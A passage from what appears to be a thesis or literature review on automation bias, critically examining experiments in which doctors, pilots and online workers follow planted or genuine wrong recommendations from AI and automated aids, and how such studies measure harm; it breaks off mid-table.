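If a reviewer first estimates 40, sees a recommendation of 80 and settles on 70, the weight is 30/40, or 0.75. It is 0.75 whether the true value is 80 or 40, so a high weight shows influence but not necessarily error.

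Romeo and Conti required studies to focus on automation bias or over-reliance, and they excluded some that didn't explore its cognitive causes enough. Researchers who looked for the bias and found nothing may be less likely to write a paper focused on it, so the share of positive findings in their review is not a reliable measure of how common the bias is.

### Trust, confidence and pressure

Goddard and colleagues call the factors that strengthen or weaken automation bias "mediators". They consider trust possibly the strongest, especially when people trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. In three experiments with several simultaneous tasks, participants who were more confident in their own judgment relied less on the system. Dreiseitl found that dermatologists were more willing to accept a system's advice when they were unsure of their own diagnosis. The dermatologists changed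 24 percent of their decisions, but Dreiseitl didn't assess whether the changes were appropriate, so the result shows a willingness to take advice but doesn't show bias.

Later experiments suggest that trust explains only part of the behavior. Romeo and Conti cite Küper's study of dermatologists, in which trust accounted for at most 24.1 percent of the variation in reliance, including reliance on correct advice. They also cite Gaube's study, in which radiologists rated advice from an AI as lower in quality but still followed it. So a hospital can't rule out the bias by asking its doctors whether they trust the software.

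A more reliable system can make people worse at catching its failures. In an aviation study by Bailey, included in Goddard's review, participants detected 51.7 percent of failures when the automation was highly reliable and 66.7 percent when it was less reliable. People could still miss fewer failures in total with the more reliable system, because it fails less often.

Workload, time pressure and difficult tasks mostly increase reliance. But Xu found that people performed better on harder trials, perhaps because they looked at the data more closely. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites work by Heudel and colleagues in which the bias was strongest in ambiguous cases, with uncommon conditions and under time pressure. A second hypothesis would also be most useful in ambiguous cases and with uncommon conditions.

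### Verification complexity

Participants had a single task in three of the four trials that Goddard pooled, although many researchers expected automation bias only when people do several things at once. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* similarly ties complacency to multitasking in its attention-based account.

A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera compared human factors research with health care research. As Romeo and Conti summarize it, the review attributes the bias more to mental load than to the number of tasks. Much of that load comes from verification complexity, or how hard it is to check whether the system is right. The harder the check, the more likely people are to trust the system when they shouldn't.

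This accounts for both kinds of finding. Checking one gauge takes a glance, so a pilot with a single gauge has little reason to skip it. With ten gauges and a joystick, the checks add up. A doctor with one electrocardiogram may face as much work as the pilot with ten gauges, because she has to find the small wave before each beat, compare the intervals between beats and consider whether a tremor has disturbed the tracing. She could therefore show the bias even with one patient and no distractions.

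Losing hypotheses could be one reason a check is hard, since a doctor who hasn't thought of early beats must search the tracing for anything that seems wrong. But verification complexity doesn't measure the loss directly, because even an easy check, such as looking for the missing wave, doesn't supply the correct diagnosis.

Experiments give the idea mixed support. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Coiera and colleagues varied task complexity and interruptions and found that neither affected automation bias errors. In a hiring experiment by Kupfer, which Romeo and Conti review, participants who checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. But these participants may already have been better judges of candidates.

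### Explanations of the AI's answer

Romeo and Conti find that explanations of an AI's recommendations often don't help, even though they should make checks easier for people who skip them because they are hard. In a study by Cabitza, explanations increased trust in the AI without improving diagnoses. Rezazade Mehrizi gave radiologists heatmaps, colored overlays that highlight parts of an image. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they tended to promote overdiagnosis, probably because the radiologists focused on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. Other researchers found that complex explanations added to the mental load, and that very simple ones were especially misleading when the AI was wrong.

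Vasconcelos reached a more favorable result with 731 people who solved mazes, finding that explanations can reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to use. In terms of the earlier inequality, a useful explanation lowers *c*, the effort of looking for an error. A paragraph of reasons that takes as long to check as the original problem doesn't lower *c*, though it may well make the answer more convincing.

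Many studies of people who analyze data or make decisions with AI have found automation bias, while others have found little or none, even when the systems worked in much the same way, by suggesting one answer for the person to accept or reject. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) tried to resolve these contradictions by comparing the tasks in 37 studies, selected from 144 papers. They blame poor descriptions of tasks, experiments without a realistic context and too little testing with the people who would use the system.

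In their account, experts analyzing data usually begin with a hypothesis, look for findings that bear on it and form new hypotheses from what they learn. Many AI systems instead carry out the whole analysis and leave the person to agree or disagree with the conclusion, which skips the step of forming a hypothesis.

### Does experience protect reviewers?

The reviews report conflicting findings about experience, sometimes within the same review. Goddard found eight papers on the subject, which suggest that people new to a task follow wrong advice more often but also benefit most from the software overall. Experience with the system itself can have the opposite effect. Bailey's participants became worse at monitoring the automation the longer they used it.

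Romeo and Conti call professional experience the most critical protective factor, but the evidence they review supports a weaker conclusion. Dratsch's inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists rated 79.7, 81.3 and 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, and 19.8, 24.8 and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, and even the very experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the AI was simulated and that its suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, so these rates don't carry over directly to practice.

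Some of the disagreement may exist because "experience" covers several kinds of knowledge. Ziadeh and Knoche separate knowledge of the subject, of data analysis and of AI. A cardiologist may know a lot about cardiology and little about AI. In the 9,000-person experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, people who knew very little about AI tended to avoid its advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew the most relied on it appropriately. This pattern will not show up in a study that sorts people only by years in their profession.

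Three of the studies Romeo and Conti reviewed found no automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran one of them, which included the work on negatively stereotyped minorities discussed earlier. Selten tested 124 police officers, and Bashkirova and Krpan tested 114 people on mental health diagnoses. In all three studies, participants followed recommendations mainly when these matched what they already believed. Romeo and Conti object that people can express reluctance and still follow wrong advice, as Gaube's radiologists did. Their warning about attitudes is fair, but it doesn't explain why participants rejected recommendations that contradicted their own judgment. These results suggest that professionals who already have a hypothesis often keep it, but they are weaker evidence about professionals who see the system's answer before forming one.

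### Remedies and the evidence for them

The abstract of Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's review lists training, accountability and several design changes as ways to reduce the bias. The thesis shows that there was little evidence for each.

| Remedy | Effect reported by Goddard | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Making people accountable | Fewer errors in two studies. In a third, instructions made no difference, but people who felt accountable made fewer errors. | Conflicting. |
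| Training | Fewer errors, particularly commission errors, in some work and no effect in other work. | Conflicting for automation bias, better for complacency. |
| Less prominent advice | People followed wrong advice more often when it was prominent. | One study. Moving a monitoring display had no effect on complacency. |
| A confidence level with each recommendation | Pilots relied on the system more appropriately. | One study of 30 pilots. |
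| Information about the situation instead of a command | Imperfect systems misled people less. | One study. |
| An account of the system's reasoning | More appropriate reliance. | One study, with details that point the other way. |

The last row refers to experiments by Dzindolet. In one, students who learned why an automated aid might make mistakes trusted it more and were more likely to rely on it. Students also relied on an inferior aid as much as on a superior one. Goddard notes the potential for misuse in her appendix, so her favorable summary in the main text is hard to accept.

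Evidence that accountability reduces automation bias has since weakened. Kupfer found that emphasizing responsibility had no significant effect on how carefully people checked an AI's recommendations, though telling them that the AI could be wrong did make them check more. Lyell and Coiera considered accountability ineffective on its own.

### Studies that recorded the alternatives

At least three of the 74 studies in Goddard's review recorded which alternatives people considered. None of the three measures that Romeo and Conti describe (agreement, complete changes of answer and weight of advice) records those alternatives.

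In Friedman's study, 216 physicians and medical students listed their hypotheses before and after they consulted diagnostic software. They added the correct diagnosis in 12 percent of cases and dropped it in 6 percent. Berner's 70 residents, who used one of the same programs, gained 20 correct diagnoses and lost 21. When the software prominently displayed a correct diagnosis that a resident had missed, the resident added it in seven of eight cases. These programs offered several diagnoses at once, so the results apply better to software that suggests possibilities than to software that gives a single answer.

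Layton gave 30 airline pilots a flight-planning problem and compared three versions of a computer aid. When the computer suggested a poor route, 40 percent of pilots chose it, compared with 10 percent of those who had to sketch their own routes. Pilots who saw the suggestion thought less about how uncertain the weather forecast was. Yet Layton found clear evidence that the pilots who over-relied on the computer and accepted the poor route had come up with other routes and evaluated them.

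## Experiments that plant wrong recommendations

In ordinary work, people often learn that a recommendation was wrong only long afterward, if at all. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing cases with a known right answer, attaching a wrong recommendation to some of them and counting how many reviewers follow it. They also decide which reviewers see the wrong recommendation, so they can attribute a difference between two groups to it, which a hospital can't easily do from its own records.

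Researchers can compare the answers of reviewers who see wrong advice with those of reviewers who see no advice, see correct advice, or get the same wrong advice from a person. They can also compare them with the same reviewers' earlier answers. Researchers need a group without advice to measure how many mistakes the wrong advice added, but several recent trials don't have one.

The early aviation experiments compared people with and without an automated aid. In the simulated engine fire described earlier, pilots with the electronic checklist shut down the wrong engine three times as often as pilots without it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's 1999 flight simulation also had a group without the aid. That group's results showed how many events students miss on their own, but couldn't be used to compare commission errors, because those students had no automated instructions to follow.

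*Black Box Warning* quotes Skitka and colleagues' argument that automated cues make people less likely to "seek out other diagnostic information". That argument is about how people think, but the simulation recorded which buttons they pressed. Later experimenters used the same design and kind of measure in medicine and office work.

### Harm from wrong advice and loss of right advice

In Dratsch's 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists read mammograms far less accurately when the suggested category was wrong than when it was right. Qazi and colleagues made the same comparison with a language model in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written patient cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically.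 They could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and they could also use conventional references. Half of the physicians received the model's unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received which version. The group given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9 percent, and the group given recommendations with errors averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5 and 76.1 percent, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

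These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the gap in top diagnoses on the flawed cases would be twice as large, or about 29 points before adjustment. The physicians would then have named the right diagnosis first in roughly 62 percent of the cases with a wrong recommendation. So wrong advice may have greatly reduced accuracy on those cases while leaving most answers right.

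How much of the gap is harm is another matter. It splits into two parts:

accuracy with right advice − accuracy with wrong advice = (accuracy with right advice − accuracy alone) + (accuracy alone − accuracy with wrong advice)

The gap between physicians' accuracy with right advice and with wrong advice combines the help they lost and the harm the wrong advice did. Suppose accuracy is 90 percent with right advice and 62 percent with wrong advice. If physicians working alone would have reached 75 percent, then 15 of the 28 points are lost help and 13 are harm. If they would have reached only 62 percent alone, the wrong advice did no harm. Qazi and colleagues had no group without AI, so we can't tell from their trial how much of the gap was harm.

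*Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the Saudi university KAUST's summary of a talk about this research, describes the 14-point drop as "relative to unassisted physicians", but the trial had no unassisted group. The summary also mentions an earlier trial in which AI-literacy training improved diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points. If trained physicians gain that much from a model that is right, much of the 14-point gap could come from losing that help.

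The trial was also small. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 enrolled participants, six more than the results cover. With 22 people in each group, a few dropouts could shift the averages if they left one group more often than the other. (A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, went on to test a remedy with 72 physicians.)

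In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave studied "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They gave participants reasoning puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult an AI assistant, which hidden instructions made right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, accuracy was about 25 points higher than without AI when the assistant was right and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. A trial that compared only right and wrong advice would have found a gap of about 40 points, but about 25 of those points would have reflected the absence of helpful advice rather than harm from wrong advice.

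The remaining 15 points are good evidence that wrong advice does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a similar result from a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below the baseline. Shaw and Nave's puzzles each have one right answer that a participant can work out from the text. A doctor reading an unclear tracing first has to think of the possible rhythms, so the 15-point figure can't be applied directly to her.

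Qazi and colleagues' scoring came closer than most to measuring lost hypotheses. Graders assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. But the main result combines these scores into one percentage, so a physician could lose points because she listed fewer diagnoses or because she listed the same ones and argued for the wrong one.

### Counting switches from right to wrong

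Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking each reviewer for an answer before and after showing the advice, then counting only the switches from a right answer to the wrong answer the advice gave.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used the measure with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation in a sample with too few tumor cells. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the estimates with an AI prediction on the screen. The errors came from a working model and were not planted. The model's detections were highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

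An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the minimum for one common test. In 38 of 560 assessments (7 percent), an expert who had been right followed the AI's prediction to the wrong side. In 29 assessments, an expert who had been wrong followed it to the correct side. Overall, the estimates still became more accurate. Without time pressure, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

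Both can be true because of the cutoff. An expert who moves from 24 to 26 percent when the true figure is 20 counts as having switched, although she has barely changed her mind. If she moves from 55 to 40 when the true figure is 60, that doesn't count, although she is now much further off.

There were 19 switches under time pressure, in the form of a ten-second countdown, and 19 without it. The errors in those switches averaged 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. Rosbach and colleagues had too few cases to test this difference statistically, so they could only describe it.

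They note that their 7 percent falls within the 6 to 11 percent that Goddard found in earlier studies, and take this as a sign that the bias is fairly robust across clinical fields. The agreement may be a coincidence, because their rate, like the earlier ones, wrongly includes cases in which no such switch was possible.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports a study in which clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. They changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one in 46 of 1,300 assessments, or 3.5 percent. In 33 of those 46, the AI had also given the right diagnosis, so at most 13 changes, or 1 percent of all assessments, came from following wrong advice.

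That 1 percent is low partly because the AI was seldom wrong when the clinician was right. The published counts imply that this happened only 41 to 46 times, and that clinicians gave up their right answer in about three of every ten of those cases. A hospital needs the 1 percent to estimate how many patients the tool might harm, and the three in ten to judge whether its clinicians can resist a wrong recommendation.

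The 33 odd switches also show that the measure needs a control group. The pathology experts made their two estimates two weeks apart, and some whose first estimate was near the 25 percent line would have crossed it on a second unaided reading. Rosbach and colleagues did not collect a second unaided reading, so they could not subtract the switches that would have happened without the algorithm's advice.

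The same problem affects their estimate of anchoring. In a statistical model of the second estimates, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44, which they interpret as nearly equal influence. But the expert's estimates and the AI's prediction were based on the same tissue. If her first estimate was poor, a fresh one would tend to be closer to the truth, and so closer to a good prediction, even if she never saw the prediction. Some of the 0.44 may therefore come from her re-examining the tissue rather than from the AI's advice.

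### Reviewers who make the same mistake without seeing it

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to separate doctors' agreement with an AI from its influence on them. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients voiced by a language model. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and produced diagnoses. The doctor saw these diagnoses in 140 consultations, while in the other 120 the system recorded them without showing them to the doctor.

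When the doctor saw a wrong leading suggestion, her first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57 percent). When the wrong suggestion was hidden from her, her first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40 percent). At that rate, about 21 of the 29 matches would have happened without her seeing the suggestion, so the 57 percent figure alone would overstate automation bias.

The adjusted difference was 17 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 36.8. This is compatible with either no effect of the display or a large one, so it doesn't show that the assistant was harmless. But the 57 percent would have been misleading without the hidden suggestions for comparison.

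The setup partly explains why the doctor and the assistant shared so many errors. The assistant's only input was the conversation, so if the doctor never asked about a symptom, both lacked that information. The same happens when an AI agent and an engineer read the same incomplete error log. Their agreement is little evidence that they are right, even if neither has influenced the other.

Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the list included the right one in 75 percent of consultations with the assistant visible and 65 percent without it. The assistant displayed several possible diagnoses and questions to ask, so a longer or better list may have come from the screen. Cusacovich and colleagues did not record which diagnoses the doctors had thought of themselves, so the higher rate is not clear evidence against the idea that recommendations narrow the reviewer's thinking. The paper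 lists the assistant's manufacturer among its affiliations. The doctors without the assistant were not allowed to look anything up, which probably made it seem more useful than it would be in a real clinic.

The benefit was concentrated in the hardest quarter of cases, where the assistant added 44 points. In the easiest quarter, doctors with the assistant did 8 points worse. That drop could come from how difficulty was defined, rather than from AI distracting doctors from obvious answers. Cases were classed as hard or easy by how well the few doctors in the unassisted group had done on them. If those doctors got a case right by luck, it would count as easy, and the assisted group would look worse by comparison. Cusacovich and colleagues treat the pattern as a hypothesis for later studies.

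### Which errors reviewers catch

Medical trials rarely have enough participants to compare one type of error with another. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked the value as correct or incorrect. The experimenters had written these suggestions by hand. They scored the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

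Workers caught 82 percent of errors with garbled digits and about 77 percent of those in which the suggestion was a real number from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught 31 percent of the errors that they could recognize only by understanding the definitions in the instructions.

The 31 percent is more likely to reflect workers' failure to understand the difficult tables than deference to the AI. On another difficult table, the AI's suggestion was right, but only 21 percent of workers accepted it, and deferential workers would have accepted it more often. Beck and colleagues had no group that extracted the values unaided, so they can't say how many the workers would have got wrong on their own.

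Half of the workers only had to mark a wrong value as incorrect. The other half also had to enter the right value, so they could reject a recommendation only by supplying an independent alternative. This second group rejected fewer recommendations, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68 against 66 percent), but about the same in a statistical model that included other factors.

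Beck and colleagues attribute the drop in corrections to effort, since pressing "correct" saved the workers a step. Some workers may also have sensed that a value was wrong but been unable to find the right one. An official who has to give a reason before overriding a fraud flag is in a similar position. If she accepts the flag, the record doesn't show whether she did so out of laziness or because she had no other explanation.

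Showing workers three wrong suggestions at the start, rather than three right ones, made no clear difference to their accuracy on the remaining tables, and neither did a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers. Workers who had expressed skepticism of AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate because they let fewer errors through, although they also rejected more correct suggestions.

### Outcomes that contradict the AI

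*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether reviewers who follow wrong advice can still learn from the outcome. Its two experiments had 105 and 118 participants, recruited online, who said they worked as doctors. Each treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The participant decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

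The labels were unrelated to patients' recovery. In the first experiment, 70 percent of treated patients and 20 percent of untreated patients recovered, so the drug's effectiveness was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Doctors rated it 69.5 for patients labeled highly sensitive and 51 for the others. In the second experiment, 70 percent recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0. Doctors rated it 67.6 for patients labeled highly sensitive and 47.2 for the others.

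By acting on the label, the doctors limited the evidence that would have shown it was wrong. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to 89 percent of the patients with the favorable label, or about 27 of 30, which left only about three untreated patients for comparison. They treated 56 percent of the other patients, which left about 13 for comparison, and their average rating for that group was almost exactly right.

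Lack of evidence explains the second experiment less well, because the doctors left about 19 patients with the unfavorable label untreated and saw them recover as often as the 11 they treated. They still credited the drug with a sizable effect. Psychologists have found that people overrate useless treatments when most patients recover anyway, even when no AI is involved. Vinas and colleagues had no group that saw unlabeled patients, so only the 20-point gap between the labels can be attributed to the AI, not the belief that the drug worked at all.

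The gap doesn't prove poor reasoning either. The doctors knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to think that the classification was untested. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to it may have been sensible, like following a clinical protocol, but maintain that the doctors should at least have rated the drug by the recoveries they saw. In the first experiment, the researchers also asked the doctors about their attitudes to AI and how reliable they thought this system was, but neither predicted how they used the labels.

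The correct alternative hypothesis in this task was that the labels were useless. No one asked the doctors whether they had considered it. Some may have done so but thought 60 patients were too few to justify rejecting the labels of a system that, as far as they knew, was based on data from thousands.

### Error rates higher than most workplaces would accept

Experimenters need enough wrong recommendations to measure their effect, so they plant far more than a useful system would make. The table compares how often recommendations were wrong in each experiment, including those that relied on a system's own mistakes.

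| Experiment | Reviewers | Wrong recommendations | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, Mosier and Burdick | 80 students | 6 of 100 events, plus 6 with no prompt | Students without the aid |
| Dratsch | 27 radiologists | 12 of the last 40 | Right suggestions |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | 3 of 6 | Right recommendations |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online workers | 4 of the 7 scored | Other versions of the task |
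| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | Substantial errors on about half, not planted | The same experts' earlier estimates |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 family doctors | 98 of 260, not planted | Suggestions the doctor did not see |
| Vinas and colleagues | 223 physicians | All labels meaningless | Patients with the other label |

A high error rate can distort the results in either direction. Reviewers who see many errors may become more careful than they would be at work. Bailey's pilots, described earlier, caught a smaller share of failures when the automation was more reliable. If that holds for doctors, a trial with errors in half of the cases understates how often they would miss a rare error. But the effect may be weak in a short session, since the online workers who saw three wrong suggestions in a row carried on as before.

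The error rate also determines which kind of reviewer scores best. In an invented example, a skeptical worker rejects 75 percent of wrong suggestions and 30 percent of right ones, while a trusting worker rejects 65 percent and 20 percent. When four of seven suggestions are wrong, the skeptic is right 73 percent of the time and the trusting worker 71 percent. When one in 20 is wrong, the skeptic is right 70 percent of the time and the trusting worker 79 percent. An employer who hired skeptics because of Beck and colleagues' result could therefore end up with more mistakes, which would be worthwhile only if a missed error did much more harm than a needless correction.

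### Whether it matters that the adviser is a machine

The term "automation bias" suggests that people defer to machines in particular. Testing this requires a comparison with human advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc made that comparison in three survey experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Some participants saw a prediction attributed to an algorithm, and others saw an equivalent prediction attributed to a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three experiments. The last and largest experiment was conducted with civil servants, so it is some of the most relevant evidence on officials.

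Participants were more willing to follow advice that matched a stereotype only in the second study, and this didn't depend on whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants didn't show this tendency. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were more alert to the problem because of a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases. If so, the result might have been different in another year.

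These results are strong evidence that people are not especially susceptible to advice from machines. They are weaker evidence about whether advice misleads people, because the algorithm and the expert could have misled participants equally often. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among ordinary internet users, in a version of their experiment that did not attribute the labels to an AI. If a displayed answer crowds out other answers in memory, human and machine advice should have equal effects.

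Reviewers also reject advice that would have helped them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomized trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it scored 74 percent, although the model alone scored 92 percent. In the ear disease study, clinicians were right in 32 percent of the cases where they overruled the AI and 96 percent of the cases where they deferred to it. The AI's advice corrected far more mistakes than it caused, so encouraging clinicians to resist it would probably have harmed patients.

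### What agreement with a wrong answer leaves open

Suppose the doctor from the emergency department takes part in one of these experiments. The experimenters have changed the printout to "atrial fibrillation" on a tracing that shows early beats, and she agrees with it. They record one commission error, but at least three different thought processes could have led to it.

She may never have thought of early beats. She may have thought of them, compared them with the printout and wrongly decided that atrial fibrillation was more likely. Or she may still have favored early beats but gone along with the machine, because she believed it was right more often than she was or because overruling it would mean extra paperwork. She has lost a hypothesis only in the first case, and only if she would have thought of early beats without the printout.

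An experiment's design partly determines whether it can detect reviewers who give up a right answer or reviewers who never think of it. When reviewers answer before they see the advice, every right-to-wrong switch involves someone who had the right answer and gave it up. This design can't detect reviewers who never think of the right answer because they see the advice first. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues are a partial exception, as they may have forgotten their estimates after two weeks. When the advice comes first, as in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, reviewers can fail to think of the right diagnosis, but the score doesn't distinguish them from reviewers who considered it and rejected it.

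Confidence ratings give only limited evidence about why reviewers accept wrong recommendations. Shaw and Nave's participants became more confident when they had access to the AI, even when it misled them. That fits poorly with the idea that reviewers privately disagree and give in. But reviewers can be equally confident whether they never thought of another answer or wrongly dismissed one. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to record what reviewers look at, how much evidence they ask for and which answers they consider before deciding.

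## Experiments that record how reviewers search and which answers they consider

A few experimenters have recorded how reviewers search for answers, as well as whether they follow a wrong recommendation. They had reviewers think aloud, saved every plan the reviewers drew, tracked their eyes or collected their lists of possible answers. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether recommendations lead people to form fewer hypotheses of their own, and their results are mixed.

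### Pilots planning a route around a storm

The most detailed record comes from the flight-planning experiment with airline pilots mentioned earlier. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied how a computer's plan changes the alternatives a pilot explores. Their 30 pilots had flown commercial aircraft for an average of 9,300 hours. Each pilot thought aloud while working through the same four cases in the same order, deciding what to do about bad weather ahead.

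Ten pilots could only sketch routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel and time for each. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. For the last ten, the computer displayed a suggested route as soon as the case began, though they could still sketch routes or request others. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group explored routes in more than one direction around the weather. A route counted only if the pilot had a flight plan for it on the screen.

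| Case | The computer's suggestion | Sketching only | Suggestion on request | Suggestion shown at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasonable | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | The better direction | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | Poor | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | Efficient, but against a pilots' rule of thumb | 6 | 5 | 9 |

In Case 1, pilots who could get a route from the computer appear to have considered clearly fewer alternatives. All 30 pilots went north of the storm, but none of the 20 who could get a computer route worked out a southern one. Eighteen of those 20 flew the computer's route, compared with two of the ten who sketched their routes. Six of those ten stayed farther north, and their comments show that they were considering what would happen if the storm moved.

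Layton and colleagues reject "overreliance" as too shallow an explanation. Pilots who sketched their own route had to build it one leg at a time. To choose the leg nearest the storm, they zoomed in on the map and saw how close the shorter path came to the forecast thunderstorms, which made them wonder whether the forecast was right. Most of the others viewed the computer's finished route on a national map, where it looked fine. On this account, the computer's building the route spared pilots the work that would have brought the alternative to mind. In the memory explanation, by contrast, a displayed answer makes other answers harder to recall, as in part-set cuing.

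The pilots who requested a route are also evidence against a simple memory explanation. One studied the weather, decided to go north and then asked the computer, whose route looked "like about what I would have in mind". He had formed a hypothesis before he saw the suggestion, and he still didn't work out a second one. An engineer who asks an AI agent to write a fix she has already thought of may also not work out an alternative.

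In Case 2, considering fewer alternatives did no harm. A northern route had tailwinds and a southern one had headwinds, but the storm looked smaller to the south. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 percent more fuel. Three sketchers never looked at the winds. Of the other 20 pilots, 19 went north, although fewer of the 20 had compared both directions.

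In Case 3 the computer suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms because its program treated the forecast as certain. Of the ten pilots who saw this suggestion at once, nine explored another direction, more than in either of the other groups. Four of the ten still chose the eastern route, compared with three of those who could request a route and one of those who only sketched. If the suggestion made no difference, a gap at least as wide as four against one would occur by chance about 30 percent of the time, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often suggestions mislead pilots.

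Several pilots who saw the computer's suggestion of an eastern route worked out a western route, but rejected it because they found moderate turbulence along its last third. They then accepted the computer's route by default, without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. One of them said afterward that he preferred the western route. These pilots had an independent alternative, but they rejected it for a single flaw and didn't examine the computer's route as closely. A pilot who sketched a route without seeing any suggestion also arrived at the eastern route, by choosing each leg separately and never comparing the two directions as a whole.

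Over the four cases, pilots explored more than one direction 23 times out of 40 when they only sketched, 13 times when they could request a route and 22 times when they saw one immediately. An unrequested suggestion did not reduce exploration overall. But the fixed order of cases makes this hard to interpret, since pilots may have grown more suspicious of the suggestions, or better at using the tools, by the third case. The count may also favor pilots who saw a suggestion. If the computer's route counted as one direction, they had to draw only one more, while pilots who only sketched had to draw two.

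In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith (1997) reported on the 30 pilots together with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. Smith concluded that a suggestion early in a person's own evaluation can affect how they see the situation and how they evaluate alternatives. Some pilots seem to guard against this without being told to. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of pilots from four German airlines, some deliberately ignored an AI's recommendation until they had made up their minds and then used it as confirmation.

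### How much evidence reviewers require

Pilots' sketches show which answers they considered but not how much evidence they needed before choosing one. Benk and Miller (2026) measured this in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* using signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell cases apart from how readily they say yes.

The researchers recruited 320 people in the United Kingdom through an online platform and kept 290 after exclusions. In each puzzle, a participant saw 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some words were red herrings that suggested a theme that wasn't there. Participants did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. The AI's output came from GPT-4 and was the same for everyone who saw it. Its accuracy was set at 70 percent.

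One group worked without AI. A second saw the AI's yes-or-no recommendation, and a third saw it with an explanation and signs of how uncertain the AI was. A fourth got the recommendation along with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth had hypothesis-driven support, which let them explore the evidence and the uncertainty but gave no recommendation.

The analysis starts from two rates. The hit rate, H, is how often a participant says yes when the theme is present. The false alarm rate, F, is how often she says yes when it is absent. Z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, higher rates become positive and lower rates negative. The two measures are:

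d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, increases with how well a person distinguishes present themes from absent ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence she requires before saying yes, the theme is present. It is 0 when she favors neither answer, positive when she is reluctant to say yes, and negative when she says yes readily.

In a hypothetical example, a participant says yes to 25 percent of the themes that are present and 5 percent of those that are absent. Z(0.25) is −0.67 and Z(0.05) is −1.64. Her sensitivity is −0.67 + 1.64, or 0.97, and her criterion is −0.5 × (−0.67 − 1.64), or 1.16. She raises few false alarms but misses three out of four of the themes that are present.

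Benk and Miller found no significant difference between the five groups in accuracy, and none in sensitivity. The criterion did differ:

| What participants saw | Criterion compared with the group without AI |
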